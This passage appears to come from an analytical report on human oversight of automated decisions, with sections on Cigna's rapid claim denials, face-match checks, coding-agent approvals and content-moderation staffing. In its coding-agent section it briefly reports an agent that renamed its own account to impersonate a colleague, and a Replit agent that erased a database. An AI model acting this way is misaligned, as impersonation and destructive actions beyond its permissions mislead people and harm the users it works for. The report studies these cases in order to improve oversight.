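A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. One example hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a decision, which the reviewer can then revise. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance on AI, but users rated them less favourably than easier interfaces. Green considers the method promising.

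Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer is useful even when it doesn't change the outcome, because an auditor can compare the two. If a reviewer disagreed at first and gave in after seeing the AI's answer, the auditor can see that and later check who was right. If they agreed, their agreement is real evidence for the answer, unlike a click on "approve", because the reviewer reached it independently.

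The main drawback is the extra time. The reviewer has to do the whole task without help, so the operator loses time savings like the 25.9% in the law-student experiment. An operator could use the method on a random sample of cases and show reviewers the advice first in the rest, though reviewers may then be more careful in the sample than elsewhere.

Some people also dislike checking everything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 82 AI-graded test answers and 20 minutes to check them, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to get wrong. Bored reviewers are unlikely to stay careful for long, but these design workshops did not measure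 how many errors each approach caught.

The way a reviewer objects also affects whether an AI corrects its mistake. Chen and colleagues let AI systems recommend care for a patient step by step and intervened after the first mistake. Only telling the system to reconsider fixed 24.8% of errors, while stating the problem, the right action and the medical reason fixed 73.6%. But the systems introduced new and potentially unsafe elements after 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the requests to reconsider. A reviewer who corrects an AI in the middle of a task therefore needs to check what it does next, and a quota that counts each intervention as one finished review leaves no time for that.

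### Two people for every face match

The EU AI Act's two-person rule, Article 14(5), applies from 2 December 2027. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match from a biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. These systems compare people's faces or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

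Governments may waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum work, which includes some of the uses where a false match does the most damage, such as arrests like the one in Detroit. Where the rule does apply, its value depends on what "separately" means in practice. The law's introductory text allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, and says that automatically logging the two checks could be enough. Two officers at neighbouring desks who each click "confirm" below the same pair of photographs might therefore comply.

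Adding a second person doesn't by itself protect against automation bias. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were no better than people working alone at resisting the automation's errors. In later search experiments by Wolfe's group, people working in pairs still tended to miss rare targets. Double reading of mammograms does find extra cancers, but the two readers decide separately and their disagreements go to arbitration.

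A second checker helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose, in an invented example, that each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, two checkers will both confirm 16% of false matches, and three will all confirm only 6%. But a face search picks the most similar faces from a large database, so many of its false matches will be lookalikes. Suppose 30% of the false matches would fool anybody, and each checker independently confirms one in seven of the rest. Each checker still confirms 40% overall, but two will both confirm 31%, and adding a third would reduce this only to 30%.

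By the Detroit police chief's figure, 96 of every 100 matches were false. Two independent checkers would confirm about 15 of those false matches, and two checkers fooled by the same lookalikes would confirm about 30. Either pair would confirm at most four true matches, so most of the matches they confirmed would be wrong. British police seem prone to accepting false matches, since Green cites a study in which London officers judged live facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

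Requiring both people to agree also means that more true matches are rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will reject 19%. That is reasonable when the alternative is arresting the wrong person, but less obviously so when the system is used to find a missing child.

To make the two checks more independent, an operator could hide the first person's verdict from the second and give them different evidence. One might pick the suspect from a set of similar faces without knowing which one the system chose, while the other looks for records that place the person somewhere else at the time. The second check doesn't rely on facial resemblance, so a lookalike who fools the first checker is no more likely than anyone else to fool the second.

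## Human sign-off on every decision: insurance denials and coding agents

Requiring a person to approve every decision sets the review quota at 100%. An operator with too few reviewers then has to shorten each review because it can't skip cases. At the American health insurer Cigna, reviews seem to have become very short.

### 300,000 denials in two months

American health insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing such a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, since a nurse usually screens the claim before a doctor reviews it. Paying for a cheap test therefore used to cost Cigna less than denying the claim.

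Cigna changed this more than a decade ago with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It uses a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each one. When a bill arrives after treatment, software compares its codes with the list and pays the claim if they match. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

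In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit a batch of 50 denials.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours to review. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 100 doctors for six hours a day over the two months.

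Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a later lawsuit. But the workloads ProPublica found also suggest that reviews were very short. According to a company spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent 320 working hours on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

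Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screenings. It said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that doctors in its network shouldn't bill patients for what it refuses to pay. In a fuller reply, Cigna added that the software pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a physician reviews the remaining claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. Both sides mention batches of 50 but disagree about what the doctor does with them.

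Cigna's reply is a fair reason to think that most mistakes did limited harm, but much weaker evidence that the doctors were checking anything. Cigna also objects that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, but this makes little difference to the doctor, who has to decide whether the software's answer is right either way.

### What a longer look could have found

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although documenting one would normally have required a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

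More time probably would not have fixed the first review. Cigna says in the court filing that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records. A doctor who reads the same codes as the software can notice when the software has matched them wrongly, but can't discover that a patient's symptoms justified the test, just as reading a SNAP file more slowly would not reveal an unreported job.

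The second doctor did have records to consider and still reached the wrong answer. The reason in the letter was poor, and a reviewer who carefully applies a bad criterion will repeat the mistake in every similar case.

The company's own estimates show why it could not easily have paid for proper reviews. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list, which it expected to produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If an ordinary review costs a few hundred dollars, reviewing each of these claims that way would have cost more than the denials saved.

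Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who opened every file would have looked very slow on it, even if, as the company says, its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and the savings go to its clients, such as employers.

Appeals were the remaining safeguard, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If people appeal wrongful denials at the same rate as justified ones, appeals can correct at most 5% of the wrongful ones. People with a strong case may well appeal more often, but many will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal.

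### What the court has decided so far

Several Cigna members sued in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of their case to continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage the judge had to assume the members' allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

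The members' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they signed the denials. The court rejected the argument that this wording lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The court found that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the members allege, can't even oversee the algorithm.

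Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six members also lost their claims about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their bills and the members offered none in reply.

The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, lists two remaining named plaintiffs and a trial date of 30 November 2027. By the time of that filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may show how long the reviews took. The 2025 order treats 1.2 seconds as too short for oversight but gives no minimum.

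### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, passed in September 2024, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity (*California SB 1120*, 2024, in the AGORA database). Only a competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

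The state already required a licensed professional to make these denials, and the lawsuit against Cigna relies on that older rule. SB 1120 adds more specific duties about the information a decision is based on. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files would find it hard to comply. The law also covers reviews after treatment. It applies to any "software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system isn't AI.

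SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, only maximums of five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one and 30 days for a review after treatment. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but an insurer with too few clinicians can meet them by making each review shorter. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance, but they don't have to test how often their clinicians notice its errors. The California Department of Insurance's guidance on the law, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), adds neither a minimum time nor an accuracy standard for reviewers.

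Four other states followed with laws on AI denials in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's law requires a licensed physician to conduct an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment", Fox News reported. Maryland's requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI in decisions against patients, according to the American Medical Association.

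Seven more states passed laws in 2026, which RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) summarises. The National Law Review describes how Washington's law requires insurers to tell the insurance commissioner what percentage of prior authorization denials they made with the aid of AI. Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it. The table compares California's law with three of the new ones.

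| Law | Who decides on a denial | What insurers must check or report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | A licensed professional who considers the patient's history and circumstances | Periodic review of the software's performance |
| Colorado HB 1139 (2026) | A qualified professional must review the denial before it goes out | Periodic accuracy audits of the AI |
| Utah SB 319 (2026) | A reviewer using independent medical judgment | Public statistics on approvals and denials |
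| Washington SB 5395 (2026) | A licensed physician or health professional | Share of denials that AI aided |

RISE Health's summaries of the 2026 laws mention no minimum review time. The checks in the table cover the software and the number of denials, but they don't show whether a clinician would notice a wrong denial. Reviewers can be careless even when the tool is accurate, and if they approve everything it recommends, the tool effectively makes the final decision that these laws reserve for a clinician.

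One proposal came closer to measuring quality. BenefitsPRO's *California bill aims to force insurers to disclose denial rates* (2025) describes SB 363, which would fine insurers up to $1 million per case if more than half of the appeals that reach regulators in a year succeed. This would at least penalise wrong results instead of missing signatures, but the measure depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose one insurer wrongly denies 10,000 claims, 100 patients appeal to the regulator, and 45 win. That insurer would not be fined. Another wrongly denies ten claims, all ten patients appeal, and six win. It would face a fine although it made a thousandth as many mistakes.

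A minimum review time would be easy to write into these laws. It would also be easy to enforce because software records when a file opens and closes. It would work best for catching reviews too short to be real. If a file was open for only 1.2 seconds, that is strong evidence that nobody read it. But a doctor could leave a file open for five minutes while answering email. The right minimum also depends on the task. Radiologists take less than a minute to read a screening mammogram, and they find many cancers, because everything they need is in front of them.

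### When patent examiners get less time

Nobody has published the error rate of Cigna's denials at different review speeds, so the case can't show how much accuracy a reviewer loses by hurrying. Comparing fast and slow reviewers wouldn't show it either, because the fast ones may be fast because their cases are easier or because they are better at the job.

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found a way around this problem in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). An examiner at the US patent office searches for earlier inventions and decides whether an application describes something new enough to patent. The office expects senior examiners to work faster, so a promotion reduces the hours they get for each application. Frakes and Wasserman followed examiners through a series of promotions and compared each one with the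 same person at an earlier rank, so lasting differences in skill or temperament between examiners could not explain the result.

This study is the source of the finding Naito cites, that examiners search less, grant more patents and grant less valid ones after a promotion. Experience does not easily explain this, because a more experienced examiner might need less searching to reach the same answer but should not then grant worse patents. A promotion can bring other changes, such as less supervision, so review time may not account for the whole effect. The study is still much better evidence than a comparison between different reviewers.

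The study covers experts who have hours for each case and lose some of that time. Its results don't extend to reviews cut from minutes to seconds, though there is little reason to expect the effect to disappear there.

An examiner who wants to reject an application has to find grounds and explain them, so a hurried examiner grants more applications. A Cigna doctor with a batch of prepared denials had to do extra work to pay a claim, so hurrying led to denials. In both cases, lack of time pushes mistakes towards the answer that takes the least effort. If the same is true of people who check AI, designers influence the result when they decide which answer needs only a click and which needs a written reason.

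### Approving a coding agent's actions

AI coding agents plan tasks, edit files and run commands for a programmer. People can check them at two points. Many agents ask the programmer's permission before taking certain actions, and someone can review the finished code before it becomes part of the main program. If every action and every change needs approval, coverage is 100% at both points.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents regularly, 12 of them every day. They found that developers oversee an agent in four ways: they restrict what it can do before it starts, plan the task with it, watch it work and review what it produces. A rule that counts approvals would miss the restrictions and the planning, although either can prevent errors that a reviewer might not notice.

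The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They found code written by agents hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so these habits may not be typical. But they were experienced developers in well-resourced organisations, and hurried beginners are unlikely to be more thorough.

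Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users tend to move from approving each step to letting the agent work and interrupting it when necessary. They then approve far fewer individual steps, but this may not reduce oversight, because someone who follows the whole task might notice a mistake that a person clicking through prompts would approve. Usage records can't show which habit catches more errors, because they don't include errors that nobody noticed.

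Step-by-step approval may not catch the errors that matter. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the median run, the error occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible only after another 67% of the run. In a 50-step task, that would put the error at about step 9 and the first visible sign of it at about step 42. A person approving each step would have to recognise the mistake while it still looked harmless, or approve some 30 more steps that built on it.

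In one of their examples, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. Instead of finding him in the company chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Sending a message and waiting for a reply are ordinary actions, so a person who saw only those two requests would probably approve them. The renaming was the step to stop, but in a long series of prompts a reviewer could easily approve it without much thought.

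An AI model did the annotation in this study, and most of the failed tasks involved answering questions, not writing software. Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which errors likewise occurred early and symptoms appeared late. In 72% of the failures they examined, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who read the log at a few well-chosen points might therefore catch more errors than someone who approved every action separately.

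Permission prompts make more sense for actions that are dangerous in themselves and hard to undo. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a coding agent made by Replit that erased a database. A prompt just before such a deletion gives a person the chance to refuse it. The prompt is less useful if it also appears before hundreds of harmless commands, since people tend to miss rare problems and to accept a machine's suggestions.

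### When the number of code changes doubles

Reviewing finished code avoids some of these problems because the reviewer sees the whole change at once. But it takes longer, and agents can greatly increase the number of changes. A programmer who reviews ten changes a day at 15 minutes each spends two and a half hours on reviews. If colleagues produced twice as many changes, the programmer would have to spend five hours a day on reviews or cut each one to seven and a half minutes.

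*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) studied a real increase of this size. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later undid did not rise.

This is encouraging, because if the extra code had been full of obvious faults and reviewers had stopped looking, broken features and outages should have forced the company to undo a larger share of it. Software also has an advantage over patents and insurance claims, because automated tests can check some of its behaviour without using a reviewer's time.

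But somebody has to notice a faulty change before anyone can revert it. Naito similarly points out that institutions in general respond only to the errors they detect. The invented example below shows how the same revert rate can accompany very different results. It assumes that the company reverts every defective change it notices and no others.

| | Before | Twice the output, same quality and checking | Twice the output, worse code and weaker checking |
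|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective changes | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Share of defects noticed | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Changes reverted | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Defective changes left in place | 20 | 40 | 80 |

In the last column, four times as many defective changes remain, but the revert rate is unchanged. Even if the quality of the code and the checking stays the same, doubling output doubles the number of remaining defects. Whether that matters depends on what the defects do. A company may accept twice as many misaligned buttons, but not twice as many flaws that let strangers read its customers' data.

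Counting reverts also misses some faults. A developer who finds a bug will often fix it with a new change, especially if later work depends on the original. Security flaws can go unnoticed for years, and code that is merely hard to understand may never be reverted, though it slows down everyone who works on it afterwards.

Tests can also miss errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on AI-written patches that passed their tests but didn't work properly. If an agent misunderstands a task and writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass because the tests contain the same misunderstanding. A developer who treats passing tests as a guarantee is then relying on the agent's own evidence to approve its work.

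To learn whether reviewers had become less careful, the company could randomly sample approved changes from before and after the increase and have experienced developers examine them closely, without knowing which period each came from. The developers would find some previously unnoticed faults and could count how many the original reviewers should have caught.

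## Reviewer ratios and speed targets in content moderation

Content moderation is deciding which posts, videos and live streams an online platform should remove or restrict. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions and people handle some of the rest. Companies usually choose how many reviewers to employ, but China has two rules that set a number.

In January 2019, the China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body under the state broadcasting regulator, published rules for short-video platforms. According to Chinascope's *China Tightened Regulations for Online Short Video Platforms*, platforms must review every video, along with its title and comments, before release, and should have more than one reviewer for every 1,000 new videos per day. In 2020 the regulator itself required live-streaming platforms to assign one front-line reviewer to every 50 live channels,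 Chen reports in *China blocks teens, unverified users from spending on livestreaming apps*.

Earlier Chinese rules had asked only for a review team suited to the size of the service. *“最严”短视频审查新规*, a commentary by the law firm Guantao, notes that the 2019 rule was the first to set a numerical requirement, and that it is an industry norm without legal force. The association can criticise a member publicly, expel it or report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Tencent, one of the largest companies affected, told Shen (2019) that it would comply.

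### Less than 29 seconds per video

Suppose a platform releases a million new short videos a day and employs about 1,000 reviewers, the minimum under the rule. If people watch every video, each reviewer has 1,000 to watch in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than 29 seconds per video without breaks. If reviewers work five days a week, only about 714 are on duty on an average day, and the time falls to about 21 seconds, too little to watch a two-minute video in full.

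The ratio also allows a lighter workload under Guantao's reading of the rule, in which software screens every video, releases those that look harmless and sends only suspicious ones to a person. If the software flagged a tenth of the hypothetical platform's videos, reviewers would have nearly five minutes for each. But they would review only 10% of all videos and would never see the harmful ones that the software missed.

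The workloads reviewers have described are closer to the first calculation. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Content Moderators Are Overworked and Chronically Stressed*, a former team leader at the video site Bilibili says that reviewers had to process at least 1,600 clips in a 12-hour shift, or one every 27 seconds. Some handled 2,900, or one every 15 seconds. A former reviewer at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, says the expectation was 2,000 clips a day. A nine-hour shift with an hour off for a meal would leave about 14 seconds for each clip. Only a handful of people gave these accounts, so conditions elsewhere may have been better.

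Reviewers at one Bilibili office worked 12-hour shifts every other day. At 1,600 clips a shift, that averages 800 clips a day per reviewer. At that rate, a platform with exactly one reviewer per 1,000 new videos a day would fall behind by a fifth of its uploads each day if every video needed a human check.

In early 2020, people stayed at home and uploaded more videos. Bilibili's daily uploads exceeded what its reviewers could handle by a quarter, and over a million videos waited a week for review. The company made reviewers work longer hours. A queue makes a staff shortage visible, but if reviewers had kept up by watching only half of each video, the company might not have noticed what they missed.

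### One reviewer for 50 live rooms

A reviewer who divided an hour equally between 50 live rooms would watch each for 72 seconds. Live streams also leave little time to act. South China Morning Post's *No smoking, no tattoos, no bikinis* describes the streaming company Inke, where broadcasts reach viewers after a delay of 10 to 15 seconds and reviewers have to decide within that time whether to let questionable material through.

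A reviewer checking all 50 rooms within 15 seconds would have 0.3 seconds per room. In practice, the reviewer must rely on software to pick out suspicious rooms, or glance at many small pictures at once. What the reviewer catches then depends heavily on how well the software chooses, which the ratio doesn't cover.

Platforms must also report their numbers of streamers, channels and reviewers to provincial authorities every quarter, which lets officials check the ratio. But how many reviewers a platform needs to meet the ratio depends on whether it counts everyone on the payroll or only those on duty. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each.

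### No evidence that the ratios worked

No published study seems to have tested whether either ratio led reviewers to catch more violations. The nearest evidence, Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025), concerns hiring. It analysed Chinese job advertisements for censorship work and estimated that companies posted more than 1.7 million between 2015 and 2022. Hiring mainly followed changes in markets and products. The analysis could not establish that companies advertised more of these jobs because the internet regulator had penalised them.

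The study didn't examine the ratios, but it suggests that much of the growth in reviewer numbers could have happened without them. At Bilibili, for example, reviewers rose from 21% of staff in 2018 to 28% by the end of 2020. In early 2020, Bilibili received more than twice as many videos as a year earlier, so it needed more reviewers regardless of the rule.

It is also unclear how far officials enforce numerical staffing requirements. The Beijing Municipal Radio and Television Bureau's checklist for inspecting video services, *《网络视听节目服务内容和业务监督管理检查单》行政检查标准*, lists a review team "suited to the business" among its requirements for review before broadcast, which is the older, vaguer wording.

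Better compliance would not necessarily benefit the public. Han (2019) reports that the short-video rules ban 100 categories of content, including both violence and ridicule of the socialist system. If the ratio helped reviewers catch more banned content, they would also catch more political speech.

### Speed targets and weekly audits

Most companies manage reviewers with three measures: volume (items reviewed per day), handling time (average seconds per item), and a quality score. For the quality score, a more senior reviewer rejudges a sample of each person's decisions, often every week, and records how many they agree with.

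Expected handling time also determines how many reviewers a company hires. The former ByteDance reviewer told Sixth Tone that the company assumed each person would review 2,000 clips a day, calculated how many people each shift needed and considered it uneconomical to add more. The Chinese ratio instead fixes the number of reviewers and leaves the company to find a pace that gets the work done.

Facebook said in 2018 that its moderators did not have to review a set number of posts. In 2019, The Verge reported that moderators at sites run by Facebook's contractors had an accuracy target of 98%. Such a target gives moderators a reason to slow down, but even without a personal quota, they have to hurry if the company hires too few people for the queue.

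Some Chinese companies have rewarded both speed and accuracy. ByteDance graded its reviewers from A to D every month and asked those with two consecutive bottom grades to resign. At Kuaishou, another short-video company, a computer began counting break time once a reviewer's screen had been idle for a minute. One Bilibili reviewer said that a month of assigned night shifts had blurred her vision and increased her errors, which led to a pay cut.

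A 98% target is also hard to apply to one person. If an auditor checks 50 of a reviewer's decisions each week, one disagreement gives a score of 98% and two give 96%. A reviewer who agrees with the auditor 98% of the time in the long run would miss the target by chance in about one week in four.

A high score also doesn't mean that the reviewer is good at finding violations. If 1% of the posts in a queue break the rules, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will agree with a perfect auditor 99% of the time. Approving everything earns a lower score when software has filled the queue with suspicious posts. But a single score still combines two kinds of error, harmful posts left up and harmless posts taken down, so a company needs to measure them separately.

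Even a perfect audit score would show only that the reviewer and the auditor agreed. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that the people who measure a moderation system's quality share its rulebook, training and tools. Suppose the rulebook bans a slur without mentioning that members of the targeted group also use it affectionately. A reviewer who removes their jokes would still score 100%, because the auditor follows the same rulebook.

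Reviewers may also learn to predict their auditor's decision instead of judging the post, especially in borderline cases where competent people disagree. Auditors who can see the reviewer's decision may lean towards it, as second readers of mammograms sometimes did.

### What European platforms have to disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no ratio of reviewers to posts. It requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish details of their moderation every six months. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists what they must report, including their moderators' qualifications and language skills and the error rates of their automated systems. They must break down both staffing and automated accuracy by official EU language.

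This lets the public see, for example, how many people moderate content in Finnish and how often the software gets Finnish content wrong. But the accuracy requirement covers automated systems, not human reviewers. Without the reviewers' own error rate, it is hard to judge whether there are enough of them or whether they have enough time.

Since July 2025, all platforms have had to use the same template for their transparency reports. The first of these reports appeared in February 2026, and the European Commission expected that they could be checked for consistency against its public database of moderation decisions (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) did this for eight large social media platforms. They collected 630 million database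 records from the second half of 2025 and found problems at every platform.

YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, not counting advertisements, but the database contained only 170,000. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual although it made them almost instantly. Only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy in all 24 official languages. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

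The platforms reported these overall figures for their automated systems:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

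Precision is the share of the software's removals that were correct. Recall is the share of violating content that it removed, equivalent to a reviewer's sensitivity. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave harmless content alone, so it is a poor measure when violations are rare.

Suppose a million posts include 100 violations. Software that removes 52 of them, along with two harmless posts, makes 50 mistakes. Its accuracy is 99.995%, its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%, close to Facebook's figures. The near-perfect accuracy barely reflects the 48 violations still online.

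TikTok's recall figure is also strange because it is identical to the share of removals that TikTok says its software made without human review. If TikTok calculated recall that way, the figure leaves out every violation that neither software nor people noticed. Measuring true recall would require searching for violations among the videos still online. TikTok's accuracy figure points to a similar problem. If all three figures describe the same items, they are consistent only if almost none of those items were harmless ones that the software correctly left alone. That can't be true of ordinary uploads, most of which are harmless.

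### How many moderators hate speech would need

Staffing numbers are also hard to interpret without knowing how much harm a given number of moderators can prevent. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). This cut of about 41% might have let much more harmful content through, or better software might have made up for it.

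*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common hateful tweets were on Twitter, now X, and how many later disappeared. It drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy on hate. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Five months later, only about 20% of the hateful tweets were gone. Some of those had probably disappeared for reasons other than moderation, because hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than others.

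The researchers then tested whether software could do better. No model could remove most of the hate without also removing a lot of harmless content. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were rude or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. The models were much better at ranking tweets, and about half of the hateful ones fell within the top 3.2% of scores. At these rates, a million tweets would include 2,900 hateful ones. People reviewing the top 32,000 would see about 1,450 of them, compared with about 93 in a random selection of the same size.

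In the simulation, software ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they attracted in their first ten minutes, and moderators worked down the list. The researchers measured success by the share of engagement with hateful tweets that moderation prevented, because a hateful tweet does more harm when more people see it.

With the staff that Twitter had reported, moderators prevented 24.5% of this engagement on average across six languages. The results varied widely:

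- English, French and German had enough moderators for a meaningful reduction.
- Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated.
- About 1,000 moderators could achieve a high level of reduction in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result.

The differences came from tweet volume and from how well the models ranked hate in each language. A uniform ratio of moderators to posts would account for volume but not ranking quality, so it could give Arabic too few moderators and German more than it needed.

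The researchers estimated that preventing 80% of the engagement would cost about $21 million a year for German, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. For English, it would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's global revenue. They assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so real costs might be lower. But they simulated only text moderation on one platform before it changed owners, and the numbers would be different for video or for today's models. Still, the estimates make it hard to argue that Twitter left most hate online because it couldn't afford to do better.

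### TikTok's 2.5 million wrong removals

More removals also mean more mistakes, even when the software is fairly precise. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025. Software made 93.8% of the removals without human review, and TikTok says that 97.6% of these automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The remaining 2.4% were presumably wrong:

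112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million wrong removals

That is nearly 14,000 a day. Many may have been comments rather than videos, because the total includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. In the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported only about 27.8 million removals.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the precision figure. If precision were 96.6%, there would be another million wrong removals. The estimate also counts only mistakes under TikTok's own rules, so a removal that follows a bad rule counts as correct. It leaves out the roughly seven million removals in which people took part.

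### Why successful appeals are not a random sample

Under the DSA, users can challenge a decision through the platform's own complaint system or take it to an independent dispute body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures for both routes. Over two years, users contested about 165 million decisions with the platforms, which reversed roughly 30%. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

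The 30% and 52% figures cover only decisions that people chose to contest, so they don't show how often platforms are wrong overall. Someone who earns a living from videos has a strong reason to appeal, while a spammer may just open another account. Others never learn that they can appeal, or don't think one lost comment is worth the trouble. Independent bodies see an even narrower selection, since many of the people who approach them have already complained to the platform, lost, and still want to continue.

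Suppose a platform makes a million removals, of which 20,000, or 2%, are wrong, and 10% of the people with a wrongful removal appeal, as do 1% of the others. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, it will reverse 2,000 out of 11,800, or 17%. If 30% of the people with a wrongful removal appeal, the reversal rate rises to 38%, although the platform is as accurate as before.

A high reversal rate could therefore mean that the platform makes many mistakes, or that people mostly appeal when they have a good case.

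### Checking accuracy against appeals

Successful appeals can still prove that a platform made at least a certain number of mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues turn this idea into a test that compares the number of reversed removals, R, with the total number of removals, D. If R/D is higher than the error rate the platform set as its limit, the platform missed its target. This holds even if the people who appealed are unrepresentative, because mistakes affecting those who didn't appeal can only add to the total. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't apply the test to any platform's records.

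In the paper's illustration, a platform makes a million removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has a 3% limit on wrongful removals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. Some reversals may not have corrected a mistake, because a platform might restore a post out of goodwill or after receiving new evidence. But 30,000 mistakes would be enough to reach the limit, so the platform reached it unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were of this kind.

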